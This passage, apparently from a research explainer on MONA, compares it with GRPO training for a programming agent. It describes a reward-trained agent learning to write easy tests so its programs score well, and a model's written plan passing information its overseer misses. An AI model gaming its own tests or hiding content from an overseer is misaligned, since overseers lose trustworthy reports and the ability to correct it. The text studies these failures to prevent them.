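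Removing the critic doesn't have the same effect as MONA. If GRPO trained the programming agent on the total reward for both steps, a high score for the program would also reinforce the easy tests that made it possible. The preference for such tests would then be in the policy, and with no value estimate to inspect, researchers would have to look for it in the agent's behaviour or internal activations.

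A language model can also plan in its written reasoning, where it can name a resource, explain its purpose and decide how to get it before taking an action. MONA treats everything the model writes within one step as a single action, so a long plan can fit inside a step. An overseer may be able to read the plan and reject it, but a text can also pass on information that its reader misses, as in the loan summaries.
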